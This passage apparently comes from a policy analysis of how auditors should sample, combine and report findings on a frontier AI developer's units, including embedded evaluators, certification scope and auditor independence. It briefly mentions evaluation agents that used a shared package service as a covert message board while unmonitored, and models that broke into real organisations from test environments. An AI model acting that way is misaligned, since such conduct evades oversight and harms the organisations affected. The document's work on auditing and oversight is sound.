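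A random draw may also improve practice in units the auditors never visit. If every team has some chance of an audit each quarter, each has a reason to keep following the rules. The detection figures don't include this effect, and its size would depend on whether a bad finding had consequences for the team.

### Units that aren't on the list

None of these methods can select a unit that is missing from the auditors' list. Suppose the list of 40 units includes only one of the two weak ones, and the other is an agent that a team built without telling anyone. If the auditors examined 31 of the listed units, they would find the listed weak unit 78% of the time. If they examined all 40, they would always find it, but they still wouldn't know about the agent.

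IAF requires certifiers to have procedures for restricting sampling where an organisation uses temporary sites that the certificate doesn't list. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a test environment that exists for two weeks or an agent that a team sets up for one project, and an annual list could easily omit both.

The extra rules for AI management systems, as NABCB sets them out, also help a little. A certifier must make sure that the scope its client defines includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It must also check that the client's risk assessment covers services partly outside that scope, such as shared computer systems and outsourced work. A contractor's test environment should therefore appear in the paperwork even if the certifier never visits it.

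Auditors can check whether the list of units is complete by sampling from a different source. They might draw 59 automated accounts at random from the company's login records and ask whether each belongs to a listed unit, and which one. If all 59 do, the auditors can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the company's automated accounts belong to unlisted units. At a company with 1,000 such accounts, as many as 49 could still belong to unlisted units.

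## Whether findings about parts support a conclusion about the company

After auditors examine some of a developer's units, they have to combine the results into a statement about the company. Averaging the results can hide the one that matters most. Suppose auditors score how consistently each of 40 deployments follows the company's safety rules. If 39 score 95% and one scores 20%, the average is 93%.

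### Averages, worst units and floors

Auditors can combine the scores in at least three ways:

| Method | Result for the 40 deployments | Harm or question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 93% | Routine errors, where the total harm depends on how often they happen |
| Worst unit | 20% | Harms that a single weak point can cause, such as theft of the model weights |
| Share of units below a floor of 80% | 1 in 40, or 2.5% | Whether the company can get its teams to follow a rule |

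An average is suitable for routine errors only if auditors weight each deployment by its share of requests. If the weak deployment handles half of all requests, the weighted average falls to 57.5%. If it handles one request in a thousand, the average stays at about 95%, which is a fair estimate of what a typical user experiences.

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so good security in nine units doesn't make up for poor security in a tenth. Auditors should compare only the units that store the weights or can reach them, and score them on security alone. Even the worst unit's score can understate the company's risk. If ten units each have a 2% chance of a theft in a given year, and those chances are independent, the company has about an 18% chance of losing the weights that year.

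Judging a company by its worst unit understates its protection when one control can catch what another misses. If a classifier and a monitoring team each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both.

The share of teams below a minimum score helps a board decide whether to fix problems in one team or change how the whole company works. This measure treats scores of 79% and 20% the same if both are below the minimum, so auditors should also report the worst score. They should set the minimum before they see the results.

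The EU's audits of online services and the certification of multi-site organisations already let one bad result decide the overall verdict. This prevents good results from hiding a bad one, but readers then learn little from the verdict about how bad the problems are.

### How accountants audit a group of companies

Financial auditors face a similar problem when a parent company publishes one set of accounts for dozens of subsidiaries. *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, sets out the international rules. The lead firm, called the group auditor, divides the group into components. A component can be a subsidiary, a branch, a function such as payroll, or some combination of these.

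Auditors call an error material if it is large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. Aggregation risk is the probability that errors nobody has found or corrected add up to a material amount, even if each one is small. To reduce this risk, the group auditor must set a lower working limit for each component than for the group.

Suppose the working limit for a group is $10 million, and ten auditors each apply it to one subsidiary. Each could miss an error of $9 million, leaving the group's accounts wrong by $90 million. If the limit for each subsidiary were $3 million, and the auditors found every error above it, the missed errors would total at most $30 million. The IAASB allows the component limits to add up to more than the group's limit. Ten errors are unlikely to all be close to the maximum and in the same direction. The limits should normally be lower when the auditor splits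 the group into more components.

Other firms often audit individual components. They report errors, weaknesses in controls and suspected fraud to the group auditor, whose lead partner remains responsible for the overall opinion. If a firm's work is inadequate, the group auditor decides what extra work to do and who should do it. The published report can't mention these firms unless the law requires it, so the lead partner can't use it to shift responsibility to them.

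The group auditor must also check that the accounts include every business they should, and tell the board about any limits on the audit, such as restricted access to people or information. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, notes that the revised UK standard no longer divides components into "significant" and "non-significant", and that auditors instead consider the risks in all of them. An AI developer's auditors could similarly consider the risks of an internal agent even if it has few users.

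The standard also helps with deciding when a finding about one component applies to another. Auditors consider whether:

- head office designed the control and requires components to use it unchanged;
- people with similar responsibilities and abilities operate it;
- the software that supplies its information is the same;
- any automated parts have the same settings.

If a shared centre handles every component's transactions in the same way, auditors may test them as a single population. At an AI developer, asking whether a classifier is run centrally and in the same way everywhere would show whether a good result in the consumer app applies elsewhere. Asking about settings would probably have revealed that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers weren't running on contractor chats.

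### Ten conclusions at 95% confidence

Auditors also have to allow for the chance that some of their own conclusions are wrong. Suppose they reach ten conclusions about ten deployments, using methods that give the right answer 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten conclusions are right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

That is about 60%. For 40 conclusions, it is about 13%.

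Mistakes may not be independent, for example if the auditors use the same faulty test everywhere. If the auditors don't know how the mistakes are related, they can say only that the chance of all ten findings being right is between 50% and 95%.

To be 95% confident in their conclusions about all ten deployments together, auditors need about 99.5% confidence in each. To support a conclusion that each failure rate is below 5%, they would need 104 random records without a failure from each deployment instead of 59, or 1,040 in total instead of 590.

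### Money adds up, but safety may not

Accountants can set error limits for each part of a company because financial errors can be added together. If one subsidiary overstates its profit by $2 million and another by $3 million, the group's profit is $5 million too high. A missing log and an excessive permission have no common unit, so they can't be added this way. The two might never affect each other, or the missing log might be the reason nobody notices an agent using the permission.

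In OpenAI's cyber evaluation in July 2026, agents misused a shared package service while nobody was monitoring their reasoning. Monitoring might have exposed the misuse, and a more secure service would have given the agents less to exploit. Scoring the two weaknesses separately wouldn't have shown how much worse they were together. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together, so an auditor could give every unit a good score and still miss the danger.

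Errors in accounts can also cancel out. If one subsidiary overstates its profit by $2 million and another understates its profit by the same amount, the group total is correct. In an AI developer, by contrast, an excellent chatbot team does not offset an unmonitored agent elsewhere in the company.

The arithmetic works better for a harm that auditors can express as a probability. If a company will accept a 1% chance of its weights being stolen in a year, and stores them in ten places with independent risks, the chance of theft from each place can be only about 0.1%. But auditors would struggle to show that the chance of a state stealing the weights from one server cluster is 0.1% rather than 1%.

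Developers can still organise their audits like a group audit, in which the other auditors report weaknesses to the lead auditor and someone checks that the list of units is complete.

### What a certificate leaves out

Many developers publish security certifications, but each one's scope limits what it can show about the company. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent auditor assesses a service provider's controls against criteria for security and sometimes related subjects such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period.

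Companies often share these reports only with customers, but METR has made one of its own public. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), the auditor, Insight Assurance, states several limits:

- **System:** The report covers the platform METR uses to run model evaluations. It excludes developers' sandboxes and accounts outside the live platform.
- **Date:** The opinion applies to 1 August 2025, although the auditor signed it on 16 December. The auditor warns that controls may become inadequate as conditions change.
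- **Operation:** The auditor concluded that the design was suitable, provided that the controls operated effectively.
- **Supplier:** Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts the platform, and the auditor didn't examine its services. The opinion also depends on AWS applying the controls that METR's design assumes.

Because of the last condition, a reader who combines reports to get assurance about the whole service also needs a report on AWS that covers the right controls and dates. METR reviews such reports at least once a year.

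OpenAI runs far more than METR does. Its most recent SOC 2 Type 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, and only authenticated users can read it. The public can see which products are in scope in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026). In OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the company also describes the scope of its management system under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Together, these pages give the following picture:

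| What OpenAI runs | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| API, Codex and ChatGPT plans for organisations | In scope | In scope as business products |
| ChatGPT plans for consumers | Not listed | In scope as consumer products |
| Models | Not listed separately | In scope |
| Internal agents | Not listed | Not mentioned |
| Training runs | Not listed | Not mentioned, but OpenAI's role as an AI "producer" may include them |
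| Cyber evaluations and other test environments | Not listed | Not mentioned |

A public scope list gives no grounds for assuming that unlisted units are well protected or share infrastructure with listed products, though both are possible. OpenAI also leaves a box blank both when a product is out of scope and when the certification doesn't apply to it, so readers can't tell which is the case.

The SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. An auditor could therefore reach a favourable conclusion about ChatGPT Enterprise without testing whether it helps people plan cyberattacks. The period covered includes late June 2026, when a security tool at OpenAI flagged evaluation agents that were using the package service as a message board. A favourable report on the listed products could be accurate without giving customers any information about those agents.

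The ISO/IEC 42001 scope is wider, but it concerns how OpenAI manages AI, and a sound process for assessing risks doesn't establish that every product is safe. Scope statements can be more precise than OpenAI's short description. ServiceNow, a business software company, names the AI features that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate supports, its role as a producer and provider of AI, and the dated version of its list of applicable controls, so a customer can ask for that exact list and check it.

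Anthropic lists SOC 2, ISO 27001 (a security standard) and ISO/IEC 42001 for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, and directs readers to a separate page for consumer products. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, a Texas certification document, places Claude for Enterprise in a "production environment" that has had a SOC 2 Type II assessment. That description gives no assurance about Anthropic's research clusters or the contractor's test environments where Anthropic's models broke into real organisations.

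Gomez and colleagues accept that these certifications increase confidence in particular technical claims. But more certifications of the same products wouldn't increase confidence in the company's governance.

### Two conclusions from the same findings

An audit conclusion can be worded so that readers miss a weakness the auditors found. Suppose a developer has 40 deployments and auditors test three rules in 12 of them. The rules are that people must approve agents' changes to production code, teams must keep logs for 90 days, and someone outside each team must review alerts. If a deployment doesn't change code, the first rule applies to changes in its settings.

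The auditors choose four deployments because they seem risky and draw eight at random from the other 36. Eleven of the 12 deployments pass every test. The engineers' coding agent, one of the four risky ones, fails all three. The auditors could write:

> We tested three safety rules across a broad selection of the company's AI deployments. The company met 92% of the requirements we tested. In our opinion, its controls operated effectively in all material respects. We have discussed a small number of exceptions with management.

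The percentage is correct, since the deployments passed 33 of 36 tests. But a reader can't tell that all three failures involved the same agent, what that agent could do, or how many deployments the auditors left out. The auditors also don't define "material," so its meaning is unclear.

They could instead write:

We tested three safety rules in 12 of the 40 deployments on the company's list, from 1 March to 31 May. We chose four because of their risk and eight at random from the remaining 36. Eleven followed all three rules. The engineers' coding agent broke all three and merged 212 changes into production code without approval. Other deployments depend on that code, so we can't conclude that the company controls changes to it effectively. We give no opinion on whether any particular one of the other 28 follows the rules, but our random sample gives us 95% confidence that no more than ten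 of them break a rule. We had no access to test environments run by contractors. Our findings about a deployment no longer apply if its model, permissions or safeguards change.

The limit of ten comes from the random draw. If 11 of the 36 deployments broke a rule, the auditors would have less than a 4% chance of drawing eight that didn't.

The second conclusion shows a board what to repair and what remains unknown. If publishing the details would help an attacker, the auditors could publicly describe the agent as "an internal tool that can change production code". They should still report that it failed, because omitting the failure would turn the second conclusion back into the first.

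### A safety case for a whole developer

Making the conclusion clearer doesn't provide a general method for reasoning from the parts to the company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes safety cases from the safety frameworks that developers publish. A framework sets policy for the organisation, while a safety case is a structured argument that one system is safe enough, usually made before a major decision such as whether to deploy it.

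Brundage and colleagues call for an organizational safety and security case, which would be an argument of this kind about the whole developer, but they leave the method to future research.

For theft of the model weights, such a case might start with the claim that the company keeps the risk below an agreed level. The company would then have to support four narrower claims:

1. It knows every place that stores the weights or can reach them.
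2. Each of those places has adequate protection.
3. An attacker can't combine access to several places to get around that protection.
4. The company will notice if any of the first three claims stops being true.

Auditors can compare the list with login records, test each place and check the alerts. The third claim is the hardest to verify because they would have to rule out dangerous combinations, including ones nobody has thought of. Testing each server separately can't do that, and testing every pair would miss an attack that needs three.

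The rule for combining findings about theft is fairly simple, because every place a thief could target has to resist attack. For misuse that spans several products, auditors would also need to know how a weak filter in one product interacts with good monitoring in another. No standard method exists for deciding when a strong control makes up for a weak one elsewhere in the company.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, draw on safety engineering to criticise how AI researchers have used safety cases so far. Engineers in older industries develop a safety case from the start of a project until they retire the system, whereas much of the work on frontier AI concentrates on the decision to deploy. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where test flights are only one part of the argument that a plane is safe, alongside the engineering decisions that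 made a crash less likely.

They also object to splitting the argument into separate cases, such as one for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), because decisions at different stages affect each other. They discuss a proposal implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest the opposite may be true, because people who can't fully understand a powerful system depend more on the organisation around it.

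These criticisms support including governance and development in a case for the whole company, but they don't rule out examining components. Feakins and colleagues note that traditional safety cases can include analyses of both systems and components. The difficulty is in arguing from findings about components to a conclusion about the whole system. They criticise a published example for linking evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack without an argument for why the evidence is enough. A company-level case would have the same gap if it went straight from 40 favourable audit reports to the conclusion that the company is safe.

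A larger document could also give false confidence. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what a company has already decided. They also discuss an objection from the AI researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should gather evidence about risk throughout development.

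Their reply depends on companies revising the argument when evidence goes against it. In the invented audit, the coding agent failed, so the developer should have to withdraw its claim that it controls changes to production code, even though the other 11 deployments passed.

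## Who chooses the units, and what closer auditing costs

The auditors in that example found the coding agent's failures because they were free to choose which deployments to test. If the company had picked the 12 deployments and offered a well-run chatbot in place of the agent, the same auditors could have worked just as carefully and truthfully reported that every deployment they tested followed all three rules.

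A company can get this result without picking the whole sample. If two of its 40 deployments are weak, it only needs the right to withhold two, and it could give a respectable reason for each, such as security or an approaching launch. This can also happen without dishonesty, because the employee who arranges the visits will probably suggest teams with tidy records and helpful managers, and those teams are more likely to follow the rules.

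A company can also steer auditors within a unit by deciding which staff they interview, which records they see and how long they stay. Auditors who could examine the coding agent but not the company's access records would have missed the second account that ran the agent at night.

Proposals for outside audits can leave this choice open. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They work through six questions, and suggest three levels of ambition for each:

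| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm (KPMG, EY, PwC or Deloitte) | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the field |
| What do they see? | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Those documents, internal procedures and staff interviews | All of these, plus other operational evidence and technical records |
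| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of controls | Against a full list of controls |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What happens after a breach? | The company delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
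| When? | As the need arises | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

None of the six questions covers which teams or deployments the reviewer should visit, so a company could satisfy every line of the comprehensive column with interviews, logs and code from its consumer app alone.

Auditors can make steering visible by recording every unit they asked for and every refusal, with the reason, and then publishing the totals. A statement such as "We asked for 12 deployments and examined ten" would alert readers to possible steering without revealing secrets.

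### In-house, shared and outsourced auditors

The people who know a company well enough to choose the right units usually work there, which makes outsiders doubt their independence. A board can staff internal audit with employees, hire an outside firm to do the work, or combine the two, an arrangement called co-sourcing. Gomez and colleagues compare the risks of each:

| Arrangement | Independence | Knowledge | Security |
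|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium risk: auditors can report directly to the board, but outsiders may not trust them | Medium risk: the company has technical talent but may need to learn how to run audits | Low risk: auditors work inside the company's existing defences |
| Co-sourced | Low risk: outsiders take part in the most important audits | Low risk: employees know the systems and specialists fill the gaps | Medium risk: the company can keep the most sensitive material for its own auditors |
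| Outsourced | Low risk, unless the firm has commercial conflicts | Medium risk: the firm knows auditing but not the company's technology | High risk: sensitive data leaves the company, or the auditors see less |

These ratings are judgements, and they partly depend on how a company applies each arrangement. An in-house auditor who recently worked on the coding agent might be checking controls they had designed. Gomez and colleagues therefore want a cooling-off period before staff audit their former teams. An outsourced firm that also sells consulting or software to the developer has a reason to keep its client happy.

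Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists as needed. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

Co-sourcing would also let employees and the outside firm split the work of choosing units, so that neither controls the whole selection. Employees could compile the list, since they are more likely to hear about an agent that a team built in an afternoon, and the firm could draw the random part of the sample.

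However, co-sourcing may be less independent for the units that matter most. If only employees can see the most sensitive evidence, outsiders have to rely on what those employees tell them. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report was somewhat similar. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and didn't directly inspect the sensitive evidence.

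### How often to return to a unit

If a company lets auditors choose any unit but visit only once a year, the unit might have a new model, new permissions and a new team by the time they return. Gomez and colleagues describe four options for how often to audit.

**Annual audits** are the professional norm for high-risk areas, while low-risk areas may be audited only every two or three years. An annual schedule suits boards, committees and stable infrastructure better than it suits models. Developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues, so an auditor who examined one model a year would miss about two out of three.

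Audits every three or six months are rare even in high-risk industries, because one formal audit can take several weeks. Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for models and the fastest-changing controls, or for repeated checks after a serious incident.

**Ad hoc reviews** respond to something unexpected, such as a new kind of jailbreak or a release without the required approvals. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. Even this pace may be too slow for a developer that releases new models a few weeks apart.

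**Continuous auditing** uses software to test controls all the time. It takes up less of the audited team's time because the software collects the evidence. But the software is expensive to build and handles large amounts of sensitive data, and someone has to audit it too.

A developer could match these options to its units in the following way:

| Unit | How it changes | Suitable timing |
|---|---|---|
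| Release committee | Slowly | Once a year |
| Login system and log storage | Slowly, apart from individual settings | Once a year, with continuous checks on the settings |
| Public model and its filters | With each release and each new jailbreak | Every three to six months |
| Internal coding agent | An engineer can change its permissions in minutes | Continuous checks on permissions, with a full audit after a major change |
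| Test environment that exists for two weeks | It may disappear before any scheduled audit | A short check before each use |

An ad hoc review of the test environment would finish a month or more after the environment no longer existed. A short check beforehand, such as confirming that nothing inside it can reach the internet, would be more useful than a thorough report afterwards.

Deciding when to audit also means deciding who can start an ad hoc review. If managers have to approve each one, they can keep auditors away from a unit just when something has gone wrong there. The head of internal audit should be able to start a review and tell the board afterwards.

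### Examining units that contain secrets

Secrecy is probably the best reason a company could give for withholding a unit from an audit. A server cluster that stores model weights is one of the most important places to audit, and one where a careless or dishonest auditor could do the most harm. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure isn't specific to auditors, but it shows that outsiders can endanger a company's security.

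Companies can reduce the danger and still allow audits of the cluster. Under the tiered access model that Gomez and colleagues describe, auditors see only what their own work requires. Generalists read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems. Technical specialists examine weights, security incidents and tests of dangerous capabilities, but only in a clean room.

A clean room is a secure environment where auditors can study material but can't take it away. They work on virtual desktops cut off from outside networks, with the clipboard, external drives and screen capture disabled. The company logs everything they do. For the most sensitive material, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, auditors would have to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters. Lawyers and regulators already use similar arrangements when companies share confidential data during a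 merger review.

A company can also limit how long access lasts and how many requests an auditor makes. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked under such limits when OpenAI let it inspect the hidden reasoning of the models o3 and o4-mini. These limits make it harder to copy material in bulk, but also restrict how many examples an auditor can check.

Auditors often need less access than a company fears. For example, they can find out who has access to a model's weights from the permissions list and access logs, without seeing the weights themselves. If the company still refuses, the auditors can provide only limited assurance and should explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

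A disadvantage of these precautions is that someone who reads the clean room's logs can see which unit the auditors are focusing on, and could warn the team. The company could prevent this by giving the logs to security staff who have no connection with the audited teams, and withholding the logs from other managers until the audit is over.

### The time that audits take

If each audit takes 80 days, as the incident response audit does in the sample plan, auditing all 40 deployments in the earlier example once a year would take 3,200 days, or 16 full-time auditors working 200 days each. Auditing them quarterly would take 64 auditors, while auditing a sample of 12 once a year would take about five.

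The developer's own staff also lose time. Suppose the audit of the coding agent takes 20 working days in total from the six engineers who maintain it, which is less than 2% of their year. If every one of the 40 audits also requires three days from the same safety specialist, that person loses 120 days, more than half a working year. Auditing more units therefore takes the most time from the few people whom every team consults about safety.

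Homewood and colleagues expect senior managers and lawyers to lose time as well, in negotiating the terms, approving documents and monitoring what reviewers do with them. They suggest that the company appoint one employee as a liaison and review itself first so that it can fix problems early. Both steps would save time, but they would also make it easier for the company to steer reviewers towards particular units. The liaison may end up deciding which teams the reviewers meet, and after a self-review the company will know which units to hide. Auditors could reduce this problem by choosing units at random after the self-review.

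Even a developer willing to pay may struggle to find suitable auditors. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four high for experience of compliance reviews but low for knowledge of AI, and rate evaluation firms such as METR high for knowledge of AI but low for that experience. They suggest the two kinds of firm work together, although this complicates contracts and can make it unclear who is responsible for the result.

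Evaluation groups are also small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of mostly non-profit organisations that both OpenAI and Anthropic are turning to for help. If each developer wants several units audited every quarter, these groups will have to choose whether to audit a few units thoroughly or many superficially.

### The White House accord

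On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to the wording quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), each company promises to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

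The external auditor is supposed to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That makes the control the unit of audit, but the passage doesn't specify which deployments the auditor must test it in.

Companies can also apply the promise differently. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those meetings could settle who chooses the units. Until they do, each company can negotiate this with an auditor it selected.

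### What embedded evaluators can examine

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period and may notice things that a visitor would miss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring them in, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes giving evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". They would watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the partnership. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access too.

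Such broad access could lead evaluators to a weak unit that nobody thought to offer them. But Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes several of the limits:

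| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Goodfire | Models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish its discoveries |
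| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |

For these assignments, OpenAI offers assessors source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Whoever defines an evaluation therefore also decides most of what the assessors can see. All four assignments concern models, training and the safeguards around them. As ITPro describes them, none focuses on contractors' test environments, versions for individual customers, or the committee that approves releases.

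In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), outside researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might deter an engineer from telling Apollo about an unmonitored agent.

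OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but thinks OpenAI hasn't kept the pledge of employee-level access. Mother Jones is harsher, and its parent organisation discloses that it is suing OpenAI.

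The critics are right that this differs from what an employee can see. A narrow assignment can still produce good evidence, as long as nobody presents METR's findings about one training run as a judgment of OpenAI as a whole.

### Who controls what the auditors publish

A company that lets auditors choose units freely could still remove the results it dislikes. If it deletes the name of a failed unit, or the list of units the auditors never saw, readers can't tell which units the conclusion covers.

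Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

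Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

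Redactions are hard to judge from outside because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety finding. The number of agents in a training run, for example, might help a competitor and also explain why the monitors failed. A neutral person with access to both versions could tell the public whether a deletion had changed the conclusion.

METR and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI's cooperation to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They noticed gaps in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, and received a more complete set only on their third and last visit. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

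Companies may also ask for time to repair a weakness before the public hears about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included this request in the principles it published for assessors in September. A delay is reasonable if attackers could exploit the weakness, but a fixed deadline would stop the company from postponing publication until the finding no longer mattered.

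### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors often learn which unit to examine from the developer's employees, so those employees need to feel safe talking to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment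 to safety* (2026), the three warn that the firings have had a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

OpenAI gives a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It also says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and it declined to discuss the details publicly.

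The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month. The agreement counts against his prediction but doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed him.

The effect on other staff may be the same whoever is right. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees censor themselves when they fear retaliation or breaking a confidentiality agreement. An engineer at OpenAI who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may find it safest to tell an assessor very little. Having laboratory employees observe embedded evaluators at work, a proposal Reuters reported was under discussion, could have the same effect. OpenAI could reduce the fear by giving staff written rules, with examples, on what they may tell an assessor, and by allowing private interviews.

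### Auditors who want to be hired again

Critics of paid audits fear that auditors will favour the speed their clients want. An auditor who finds a serious weakness in an internal agent could delay a release worth far more than the audit fee, and the developer can hire someone else next year. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, especially in concentrated markets, and that smaller firms may feel more pressure because each client provides more of their income. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so an auditor who loses one has few other potential clients. The fear isn't far-fetched, since X replaced a relatively critical auditor under the EU's rules for online platforms.

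One reply is that companies tend to want auditors with good reputations, which gives auditors a reason to protect theirs. This works best when outsiders can eventually see that an auditor was wrong. If the report doesn't list the units examined, an auditor who visited only the best ones can always say that a failure happened in one it didn't examine.

Another response is to change how auditors are paid. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and other researchers signed a public letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Illinois's audit law similarly bans payment that depends on the result. An auditor who met these conditions could still hope for another contract. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but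 wants pooled or government money to fund this work in the long run.

METR accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, though AFP reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's caution over the Hugging Face report shows that even an unpaid evaluator can worry about being invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". With pooled funding, developers would no longer pay auditors directly, but they would still decide what the auditors could examine unless a contract or law gave the auditors that choice.
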